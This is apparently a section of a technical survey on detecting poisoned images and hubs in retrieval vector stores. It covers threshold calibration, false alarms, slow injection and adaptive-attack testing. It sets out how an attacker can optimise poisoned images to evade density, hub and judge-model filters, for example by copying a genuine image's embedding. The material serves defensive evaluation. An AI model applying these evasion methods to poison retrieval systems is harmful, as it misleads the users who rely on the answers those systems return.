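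The filters have to share a limited number of reviews. Five filters that each flag a different 1% of a million-image store would produce 50,000 alerts. It is probably better to give each filter its own share of the reviews than to review only the images that two filters flag. The two-filter rule would shorten the list a great deal, but it would also miss many attacks, because most leave only one or two traces.

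### How a store scores when nobody has attacked it

In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's hub scanner on a million MS MARCO text passages with no planted hubs. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0. Planted hubs in their other tests scored 13 to 17. They suggest investigating anything above 10, a score none of the million passages reached.

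This result is encouraging, but it compares different stores. The passages are text, and the planted hubs came from much smaller collections of about 5,000 items each. In a scan of 10,000 queries, the average item gets 40 hits in a store of 5,000 but 0.2 in a store of a million. A universal hub might stand out even more in the larger store, because its count would fall much less than the average, but a hub limited to one concept might not. Habler and colleagues also report z-scores above 20 for planted hubs elsewhere in the paper, so an operator should check which of the scanner's scores a threshold of 10 refers to before copying it.

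The audit also shows that a rank-based threshold raises the same number of alerts whether or not anyone has attacked the store. By default, the scanner labels the top 1% of items as high risk, which in this store would be 10,000 harmless passages. This keeps the workload predictable, but a fixed score threshold can avoid raising alerts in a clean store, though only if the operator has calibrated it.

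### Calibrating on clean images

The operator calibrates a filter by scoring a sample of clean images and setting the threshold so that the desired share of them exceeds it. Pathak and Sharma calibrated a filter for text hubs this way, using 5,000 documents reserved for the purpose. The threshold that flagged 1% of this sample flagged 1.2% of other random documents from the same collection. They scored each sample document as if it were not yet in the store. This also matters for density filters, because a stored image would otherwise count as its own nearest neighbour.

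A lower target false positive rate requires a larger sample of clean images. With 5,000 images, a 1% threshold is set from the 50 highest scores, and the true false positive rate will typically be off by about a seventh. A 0.1% threshold is set from only five scores, and the true rate will typically be off by nearly half, so a threshold meant to flag 1,000 clean images for review could easily flag 550 or 1,450. Getting a 0.1% rate to within about a tenth takes 100,000 clean images.

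Some detectors calibrate on far fewer examples. *MEMSAD* (2026), which looks for poisoned entries in the memory of text-based AI agents, sets its threshold using 50 clean entries and derives a limit of 0.044 on the threshold's error. That may be good enough for the 1,000-entry memories on which it was tested, but in a store of a million images, thousands of clean images could score within 0.044 of the threshold.

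If the sample already contains poisoned images, the threshold ends up too high. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 sample images are poisoned and outscore all the clean ones. A threshold set to flag the top 1% of scores then lies at the 50th highest score, in the middle of the poisoned group. The filter misses about half of any similar poison that arrives later, yet it appears to perform very well because it flags almost no clean images.

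A random sample of 5,000 images from the million-image store would rarely have this problem, because it would include any of the ten poisoned images only about 5% of the time. The risk is greater if the operator samples recent uploads during an attack. Images from before the store accepted public uploads are safer, provided they still resemble the current ones.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this problem for outlier tests in general and proposes approximately cleaning the sample first. But if the operator discards the highest-scoring 1% of a sample that was already clean and then sets a 1% threshold on the rest, the filter will flag about 2% of clean images. The operator can avoid this by checking the 100 highest-scoring sample images by hand, which takes less than an hour.

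Existing poison has less effect on the thresholds of filters that compare pairs. *CleanBase* (2026), a text defence, estimates the normal range of similarity from random pairs in a store that may already contain poison. If all ten poisoned images in the example belong to one attack, they form 45 of the store's 500 billion pairs, so a random sample will almost certainly include none of those 45. But with so many pairs, the threshold has to be extremely strict to avoid chance matches, which number in the thousands with loose perceptual hashes.

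An attacker could also shift a threshold by flooding the store with odd but harmless images. To resist this, Pathak and Sharma recommend taking the threshold from an external reference set that changes slowly.

### Why each collection needs its own threshold

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested the same detectors on a collection of 96,561 Wikipedia articles and another of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. The planted texts explained, for example, how to bypass a login system. The table gives each detector's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

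| What the detector looks for | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Texts that often come up together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Texts that come up mainly for sensitive queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopaedia but common on a security forum, so the planted texts stood out less there. The last detector depended least on the collection because it measures which queries retrieve a text rather than the text's content. Even so, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, it caught 67% of the planted texts on Wikipedia but only 17% on the forum.

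The comparison is exploratory, with only nine attacks per collection, and some of its figures are inconsistent. Thornton reports that the rare-word detector catches two-thirds of the planted texts on the forum with 68 false alarms, which would give an F1 score above the detector's listed best of 0.010. Thornton also reports alerts "per day", but these numbers are the false positive rate multiplied by the size of the collection, so they are alerts per full scan and equal daily alerts only if the operator scans once a day.

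The same is probably true of images. A chest X-ray would stand out among holiday photographs even if nobody had altered it, while an altered X-ray may not stand out among thousands of other X-rays.

A store that mixes types of image may need several thresholds. Suppose it holds 900,000 photographs and 100,000 scanned pages, and a single density threshold flags 0.2% of the photographs and 8% of the pages. The reviewer would get 1,800 photographs and 8,000 pages, and an attacker who planted photographs would face little scrutiny. If each type had its own threshold, set to flag 1% of its images, the reviewer would get 9,000 photographs and 1,000 pages. But splitting the store too finely leaves too few clean images to calibrate each threshold.

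### Harmless images that look like an attack

Many clean images share the traces that these filters look for. The table lists common cases and information that could help a reviewer judge each one. Its entries are inferred from how the filters work, since nobody seems to have measured false alarms by image type.

| Harmless images | Filters likely to flag them | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Product photos on white backgrounds | Perceptual hash, density | Product number and seller |
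| Logos and placeholder icons | Exact hash, density | Whether someone has already approved the file |
| Pages made from one template | Perceptual hash, density | The text on each page |
| Standard medical views | Perceptual hash, density | Patient or study number, and the attached report |

Grouping the alerts saves the most work. If 3,000 entries use the same shop logo, the reviewer should see the logo once, with a list of the captions that differ. The operator can then approve the file to prevent further alerts. The approval should cover only that exact file, identified by its SHA-256 hash, and captions that someone has checked. If it covered everything within a perceptual hash threshold, an attacker could slightly alter an approved logo and upload it without raising an alert.

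Large uploads on a new subject are harder to judge. When a museum adds 200 photographs of a rare kind of pottery, their embeddings form a dense group in a nearly empty part of the space, just as the embeddings from a coordinated attack would. In tests on text, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to separate coordinated poison from legitimate uploads, but it caught only 4.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Their retrieval-time filter, which also counts how many different user queries retrieve the new texts, caught all of the attacks at the same false positive rate, because people search for genuine new material in many ways.

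The 4.2% figure depends on what counts as a legitimate upload. Pathak and Sharma moved the embeddings of real groups of texts to the kind of place where an attacker would put poison. When the embeddings were left in place, the classifier separated the groups from the attacks perfectly. Real uploads on unusual subjects probably fall between these two cases.

### An order of work

The cheapest filters can run on every upload, while those that need other images or many queries can run later.

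| When | Filter | What to do with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| At upload | Exact and perceptual hashes | Hide the new entry if its text differs from that of the matching image |
| After each batch of uploads | Density and norm scores, compared with the whole store | Hide the highest-scoring images until someone has reviewed them |
| On a schedule | Hub scan with recent user queries | Review the images with the highest counts, including old ones |
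| After a confirmed attack | Search for near-duplicates and for other uploads by the same account | Hide them all, then review |

Hiding an image is better than deleting it because the operator can quickly restore it if it turns out to be the only correct answer to someone's query.

A simple hub check can also run at upload. For each sample query, the operator stores the similarity between the query and its k-th result. A new item would enter that query's top k if its similarity to the query were higher, so counting the item's hits takes one comparison per query and no search. In Pathak and Sharma's tests on text, running this check and updating the stored values took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document.

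A check at upload can't replace the scheduled scan, because users later ask about subjects that the sample queries don't cover. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, calculates how many user queries a text hub will affect before the filter can catch it:

affected queries ≥ m + (τ − c) / r, with the fraction rounded up

Here m is the number of queries needed to notice a new subject, τ is the number of hits at which the filter rejects an item, c is the number of hits the hub already gets from the old sample, and r is the number of hits that each new sample query adds. In a test with biomedical questions, m = 5, τ = 14, c = 2 and r = 1, which gives 5 + (14 − 2)/1 = 17, and the filter caught the hub after 17 queries. More frequent scanning can't lower this number, because the evidence comes from the affected queries. The formula applies while the store has few genuine texts on the subject,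 since they outrank the hub once there are many.

The index also affects how quickly the filter catches a hub. On 8.8 million passages, the hub affected about 18 queries before the filter caught it when the search was exact, and about 32 with an approximate index that found 64% of the true results. With some indexes that found less than half of the true results, the filter never caught it. Comparing new items directly with the sample queries, rather than using search results, avoids this problem.

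### Exposure between scans

Zhang and colleagues call querybank normalisation diligent if it recalculates its corrections whenever someone adds an image, and lazy if it does so only periodically. The lazy version leaves new hubs uncorrected until the next recalculation. They tested only the diligent version, which they consider too computationally demanding for real systems, so their good result against universal hubs is the best case.

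With a weekly scan, an image uploaded at a random time goes unchecked for three and a half days on average. An attacker who knows the schedule can upload just after a scan and have a full week before the next one. If users send 10,000 queries a day and a universal hub ranks first for 85% of them, it affects about 59,500 queries in that week, while a poisoned image aimed at a question that three people ask each day affects 21. The number of queries a hub can affect between scans is enough reason to run the quick hub check at upload.

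In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added poisoned texts to a small store of newsgroup posts and measured exposure. The table shows how often queries retrieved the poisoned texts when the checker had fallen behind.

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals (median) |
|---|---|
| No check | 49 |
| Show new texts at once, check later | 34 |
| Show new texts at once, hide them after one second unless they have passed | 7 |
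| Show new texts only after they have passed | 0 |

The safest policy delayed clean texts by 6.3 seconds. The one-second limit made them visible almost immediately but then hid all six in each run. Those that reappeared had typically been hidden for about five seconds. When the checker kept up, the limit made no difference.

In this comparison, the check was always right. But a real detector used by Xu and colleagues missed 63 of 192 poisoned texts and refused 65 of 320 clean ones. A time limit does not remove poison that has already passed the check. Human review of images takes hours or days, so a backlog is normal. It seems reasonable to hold back the few images that a filter flags until someone has looked at them, and to show the rest at once.

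### Slow injection

An attacker can also spread the uploads over time. Suppose five accounts each add one poisoned picture of Buckingham Palace, a month apart. No batch contains more than one, so a filter that compares images only within a batch won't detect that they form a group. Upload limits and alarms for sudden bursts don't help either.

Comparing each new image with the whole store still works in principle when poisoned images are added gradually, because they end up as close together as if they had arrived on the same day. But the first few will pass before there is a group to find, so when a new image arrives, the operator should also rescore its nearest neighbours, even if they passed months ago. Thresholds based on recent uploads are also risky, since poisoned images added steadily can gradually raise them.

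Nobody seems to have published a test of slow injection against any of these filters, on images or text. Pathak and Sharma say it could evade their detector, which looks for recently added groups, but they did not test it. They did test a related attack that splits a group of texts across the servers of a large store. When each server held at most one of the texts, a filter that ran separately on each server found nothing.

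*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) spreads a single false claim over five plausible texts and up to two databases, but does not describe spreading them over time. *RADAR* (2026) tests text defences on evidence that changes over time, and notes that most existing defences assume a fixed snapshot. It examines changes in what a system retrieves, but not whether a filter can connect uploads made months apart.

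## Testing the filters against an attacker who knows them

Most published detection rates for these filters come from attacks designed without regard to the filter. An attacker who learns which filter a store uses will make different images, and those rates may no longer hold.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses everything known about the defence and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do). If the operator changes the filter, someone has to attack the new version too.

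### How earlier detectors failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, from seven papers, for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists, and the second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows how the operator trained the detector but has to train a substitute and hope that images that pass the substitute also pass the original.

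Two of the detectors were neural networks trained on altered pictures of handwritten digits. They caught at least 98% of the images from an attacker who was unaware of them. When the attacker took the detector into account in calculating the alterations, every attack succeeded against both. The average change to the image, measured as straight-line distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detectors did poorly even against the unaware attacker, since catching 70% of altered images meant flagging 40% of clean ones.

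Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against an attacker with full knowledge, and three gave very little. The other two helped only on simple image sets.

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and broke them all. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so a filter that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another.

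The same problem has since appeared in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger adaptive attacks that bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make a model break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions.

### The general test

To test a filter on a vector store, the tester plays the attacker and looks for an image x that maximises

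retrieval(x) − λ · filter(x)

without changing any pixel by more than ε. Here retrieval(x) could be the average cosine similarity between the image and the target queries, and filter(x) is the filter's score, with high values being suspicious. The weight λ sets how much retrieval the attacker will give up to look normal. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter has λ = 0. The test then has four steps:

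1. Set the filter's threshold on clean images so that it flags a fixed share of them, such as 1%.
2. Make a batch of poisoned images for each of several values of λ.
3. Add one batch to the store, remove everything the filter flags, and run the target queries. Repeat with the other batches.
4. Report how often the attack still succeeds for each λ, and treat the highest figure as the result.

Suppose that a test produces these figures, and that images which pass the filter work as well as those which don't:

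| λ | Success without the filter | Poisoned images that pass | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 30% | 95% | 29% |

Testing only with λ = 0 would make the filter appear to cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 2%. The correct rate is at least 40%, and it could be higher because an attacker can choose λ separately for each image. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several attacks and counting an image as a success if any attack works. Two attacks that each succeed on 40% of images could together succeed on 80% if they work on different images.

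A badly built objective can make a weak filter look strong. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of objective often had this effect. If one term varies by several orders of magnitude, no single value of λ balances it against the other. A pixel likelihood can change by thousands of bits while a cosine stays between −1 and 1, so the tester should rescale the likelihood first. It also makes sense to penalise only the part of the score above the threshold, because lowering the score further doesn't help an image that already passes the filter.

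Some filters also give the attacker no useful gradient, because a hash bit jumps from 0 to 1 and a retrieval count changes in whole steps. Tramèr and colleagues list standard ways around this. The attacker can replace the step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For pHash, that could mean using the coefficients before they are compared with their median. If a density filter draws random batches, the attacker can average over many draws. Other attacks need only the filter's output.

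### What evasion costs the attacker

A filter is hard to evade when it measures something the attack depends on. Suppose a hub scan replays 10,000 representative queries and flags any image that appears in the results of more than 200. Any image that passes, however the attacker made it, appears for at most 2% of those queries. The attacker can pass by targeting a single concept, but the image then no longer works as a universal attack.

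Pathak and Sharma came close to a full test of this kind by varying how strongly their text hubs were penalized for being retrieved on other topics. At the strongest penalty, multiplying the share of hubs that passed the count filter by their success rate on the target topic gives about 4.5% success after filtering, compared with 93% for an attacker who ignored the filter and whose hubs were not filtered. The norm penalty in GASLITE similarly reduced success, to 9.6% after filtering.

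A filter is easy to evade when it measures a side effect of the attack. In one case from *DSPrompt*, the genuine entries had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the query and the poisoned entry about 0.97. The attack needed only to outrank the genuine entries, so most of that lead was unnecessary. If an attacker planted five entries at 0.97, their average cosine with one another would have to be at least 0.93. At 0.82 they would still outrank the genuine entries, but the minimum average would fall to 0.59, close to the 0.55 minimum for five genuine entries at 0.80. A density filter could therefore perform very well against the original attack but fail against one that stops at a lower similarity.

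Pixel noise and traces of editing are also side effects of some attack methods. An attacker who relies on visible false content, as in Vis-Poison, doesn't need adversarial noise or clumsy editing.

### Training a poisoned page to fool a judge

Shereen and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests on images planted in a store. The defence was a vision-language model that judged, after retrieval, whether the retrieved page was relevant to the question and whether the answer was faithful to the page and relevant to the question. Although this judge checks content and not statistics, a statistical filter would be tested the same way.

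Three small models served as judges. The adaptive attack added a term for the judge's verdict to the objective, which already covered retrieval and the false answer. The table gives average scores for attacks on a single query, where 1 means the judge found nothing wrong.

| Judge | Attacker trained against | Page relevant | Answer faithful | Answer relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | No judge | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
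| InternVL3-2B | Other models | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| InternVL3-2B | This judge | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No judge | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Other models | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | This judge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmolVLM | No judge | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| SmolVLM | Other models | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| SmolVLM | This judge | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An attacker who has Qwen2.5-3B can get a perfect score from it, although it would look like an almost perfect detector without the adaptive-attack rows. The results for the universal attack were similar.

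Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't make the system more robust. That seems too strong for an operator who keeps the choice of judge secret, because pages trained against other models did no better than pages trained against none. An attacker could still try many candidate judges at once. An operator would also need to know how many clean answers each judge would reject and how much retrieval success the attacker gave up to pass, but the comparison doesn't include either figure.

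The study also tested a simpler defence, retrieving five pages instead of one so that genuine pages dilute the false one. It measured the attack's success by the similarity between the system's answer and the attacker's, where 1 means the same words. With CLIP-L, a false page prepared for one-page retrieval scored 1.00 when the system retrieved one page and −0.05 when it retrieved five. A page prepared for five-page retrieval scored 0.79 and 0.57 respectively. With ColPali and GME, even pages prepared for five-page retrieval failed when the system retrieved five.

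### TraceGuard and the traces an attack can't hide

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested a filter for training data, not for a vector store. A few hundred poisoned image-text pairs among 100,000 clean ones can redirect a model only if they push its training in the same direction, so they have to share something, such as a trigger or a target phrase. TraceGuard looks for signs of this shared feature, which the researchers reasoned an attack can't hide.

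Using a fixed CLIP model, TraceGuard finds the ten images nearest to each image and measures how well their captions agree with its own:

support(i) = (1/k) · Σ cos(caption i, caption j), summed over the k nearest images j

A photograph of a cake with a caption about bananas gets low support, because similar photographs have captions about cakes. Five other features include the same measure in the opposite direction, how often a phrase recurs in the collection, and how much support rises when a phrase is deleted. TraceGuard ranks the pairs by several combinations of these features and removes a group that ranks high on more than one combination. It also determines how many pairs to remove.

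Li and colleagues tested the filter on 19 attack configurations. On average it removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, and it never removed less than 90% of the poisoned pairs. In 13 configurations, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the remaining data. But against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned pairs and the attack's success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%.

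The density filter of Huang and colleagues was nearly perfect in some of their own tests, but in this comparison it found only 7.4% of the poison on average and flagged 3.8% of clean pairs. Against a simple patch attack it found 4.8% of the poison and flagged 4.95% of clean pairs, which is no better than chance. The encoder may explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues used the embeddings of a model already trained on the poisoned data, while TraceGuard is meant to run before training.

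Li and colleagues also measured plain image density with the fixed CLIP model for five attacks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, density filtering caught 3% to 7% of the poisoned images in four attacks and 75% in the fifth, MP-Nav, which takes its poisoned images from one visual neighbourhood. The fixed model hadn't trained on the poisoned images, and neither has a vector store's encoder, so these figures are probably a better guide to how density filters would perform in a vector store than the earlier near-perfect ones.

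In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew exactly how TraceGuard works. The attacker changed pixels by up to 8/255 to make image and text neighbourhoods agree better, varied the wording of the target text, or did both. The table gives selected results, with success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Poison removed | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
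|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Nothing | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Pixels | 99.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Text, two wordings | 100% | 86.5% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Pixels and text, four wordings | 1.0% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | Nothing | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Pixels | 75.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| MP-Nav | Text, two wordings | 100% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Pixels and text, four wordings | 80.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
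| Text-Guided Backdoor | Nothing | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Pixels | 16.9% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Text, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Pixels and text, four wordings | 23.8% | 18.8% | 20.1% |

The changes that helped BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav poison evade the filter also ruined the attacks, as expected if TraceGuard measures something these attacks need. For Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings were enough to evade the filter without clearly weakening the attack, although the results varied widely between runs.

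The first result may be partly due to a weak attacker. Li and colleagues ran the pixel optimisation for 40 steps with two restarts, compared with the 250 steps Shereen and colleagues used, and don't describe any search over λ. A better-tuned attack might evade the filter and still work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that evading the filter always weakens the attack.

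TraceGuard removes clean data, which would be a serious problem for a vector store. It removed 5% to 10% of clean collections from a single source and 20% of a clean collection mixed from four sources. Within the mixed collection, it removed 41% of the pairs from one source and 6% of those from another. It always removes something, because its smallest initial selection is 1% of the data. In a store of a million images, removing even 5% would leave 50,000 genuine images deleted or waiting for review.

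It is also unclear how well TraceGuard finds rare poison. In a test that varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, it found none at four rates below 5%. But it found all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, where the published figures imply a rate of only about 0.3%. Li and colleagues drew different samples for the two tests, so the filter may be sensitive to the particular collection. The encoder also matters, since the filter found all the BadCLIP++ poison with one version of CLIP but only 1% with another.

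The argument behind TraceGuard doesn't apply to a single poisoned image in a vector store, because there is no training to influence and the image can work on its own.

### DSPrompt and its one competing defence

*DSPrompt* protects the retriever without filtering anything. It adds a few trainable vectors to each layer of a CLIP encoder and trains them so that poisoned entries fall in the ranking while genuine ones stay where they are. During training, an automated attacker keeps making new poisoned entries against the current version of the encoder.

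The table shows how often a poisoned entry ranked first. *DSPrompt* compares its method with only one defence, RoCLIP, an encoder-training method that the paper adapts to re-rank results. The comparison includes no hash, density, norm or retrieval-count filter.

| Attack and data | No defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 82.3% | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 71.4% | 57.6% | 4.4% |
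| Global attack, WebQA | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.3% |
| Clean-label attack, InfoSeek | 100% | 83.0% | 18.0% |

The attacks in the paper weren't adapted to the defence, although the paper describes them as its hardest test. The PoisonedEye attack includes a change designed to evade RoCLIP, and the other two follow their original papers. An adaptive attacker would optimise the images against the finished DSPrompt encoder. This would be easy to try, because the encoder is an ordinary neural network.

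It is hard to predict how well DSPrompt would withstand an attack aimed at its protected encoder. Training against an attacker can make a defence robust, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it fails when the training attacker is too weak. DSPrompt's training attacker took 20 steps per image, while the clean-label attack in the table took 300. DSPrompt still did fairly well against the longer attack, but that attack wasn't aimed at the protected encoder.

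### Passing several filters at once

An attacker who faces several filters can subtract a penalty for each:

retrieval(x) − λ₁ · filter₁(x) − λ₂ · filter₂(x) − …

Adding a filter makes evasion harder only if passing it makes a poisoned image less likely to be retrieved or to pass the other filters. Filters that use the same embedding may add very little. Tramèr and colleagues evaded many detectors by choosing a natural image and altering another until the two had matching features inside the network. In a vector store, the attacker could pick a genuine picture that already ranks near the top for the target query and copy its embedding. The poisoned image would then have almost the same norm, Mahalanobis distance, retrieval count and neighbours as the genuine one. The remaining trace would be two unusually close embeddings, but such pairs are common among harmless images. M3Att uses a similar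 method, targeting the middle of a dense cluster.

An attacker should find it harder to pass several filters at once if they use different models. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Shereen and colleagues. When they optimised a page against GME and one answering model, it ranked first for 60% to 80% of targeted queries. When they optimised it against three retrievers and three answering models at once, it never ranked first with GME and reached the top five for only 20% of queries. With CLIP-L, it still ranked first every time. Some of the drop with GME may come from optimising against three answering models, so the effect of the extra retrievers alone is unknown.

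An operator could embed each image with a second encoder and check whether it still matches the queries that retrieve it. Pages altered for one retriever usually failed on the others, so this check might catch many of them. It would miss images whose visible content matches the query, such as the pages Gemini drew with readable text.

TraceGuard's tests had mixed results. For Text-Guided Backdoor, adding pixel changes to the two wordings left detection at 12.7%. The attack's average success without a filter fell from 33.9% to 19.1%, but the runs varied too much to conclude that the pixel changes weakened the attack.

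A fair comparison also has to hold the total number of false positives fixed. If five filters flag different clean images and the total must stay at 1%, each can flag only 0.2%, so each has to let more images through. If only one of the five can detect an attack, the combination may catch fewer of the poisoned images than that filter would alone with the full 1%.

### A checklist for published tests

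Five questions help in judging a reported detection rate:

1. Did the attacker know the filter, and did the tester try several values of λ?
2. Did the attacker plant real images, or free vectors that no actual image produced?
3. How many poisoned items were there, and from how many kinds of attack? If a filter catches all of ten items, its true recall could still be as low as about 70%.
4. How many clean items did the filter flag, and did the test include a store with no poison?
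5. How often did the attack still succeed after filtering?

The table applies these questions to the main tests. No test combines real images in a vector store, a search over λ against the filter itself, and measurements of both the false positive rate and the remaining attack success. "Retrieval" in the last column means the test measured whether poisoned items were still retrieved with the defence in place, but not the final answers.

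| Test | Attacker knew the defence | Planted items | Number and variety | False positives measured | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash, Liu and colleagues | No | Images with text | 250 per store, two attacks | No, but practically none by design | Yes |
| Perceptual hashes, Jain and colleagues | Could compute the hash | Images, no vector store | 10,000 attack runs per hash | Yes | Evasion only |
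| Seven filters, Yang and colleagues | No | Medical images with reports | 40, one attack | No | Retrieval |
| Density, Huang and colleagues | In one test | Training images | Several attacks and poisoning rates | Yes | Yes |
| Norm, Ben-Tov and Sharif | Yes | Texts | Ten per subject | None by design | Retrieval |
| Editing traces, Liang and colleagues | No | Images | 180, one attack | No | Share blocked only |
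| Hub scanner, Habler and colleagues | No | Free vectors | Five or ten per collection in the main tests | Yes, with a clean store of texts | No |
| Retrieval count, Pathak and Sharma | In part | Free vectors among texts | Hubs aimed at one topic, four penalties | Yes | Retrieval |
| Judge models, Shereen and colleagues | Yes | Page images | Two attacks, five starting pages | No | Judge scores only |
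| TraceGuard, Li and colleagues | For three attacks | Training pairs | 19 configurations | Yes, with clean collections | Yes |
| *DSPrompt* | No | Images with text | Three attacks, four datasets | Effect on clean results | Yes |
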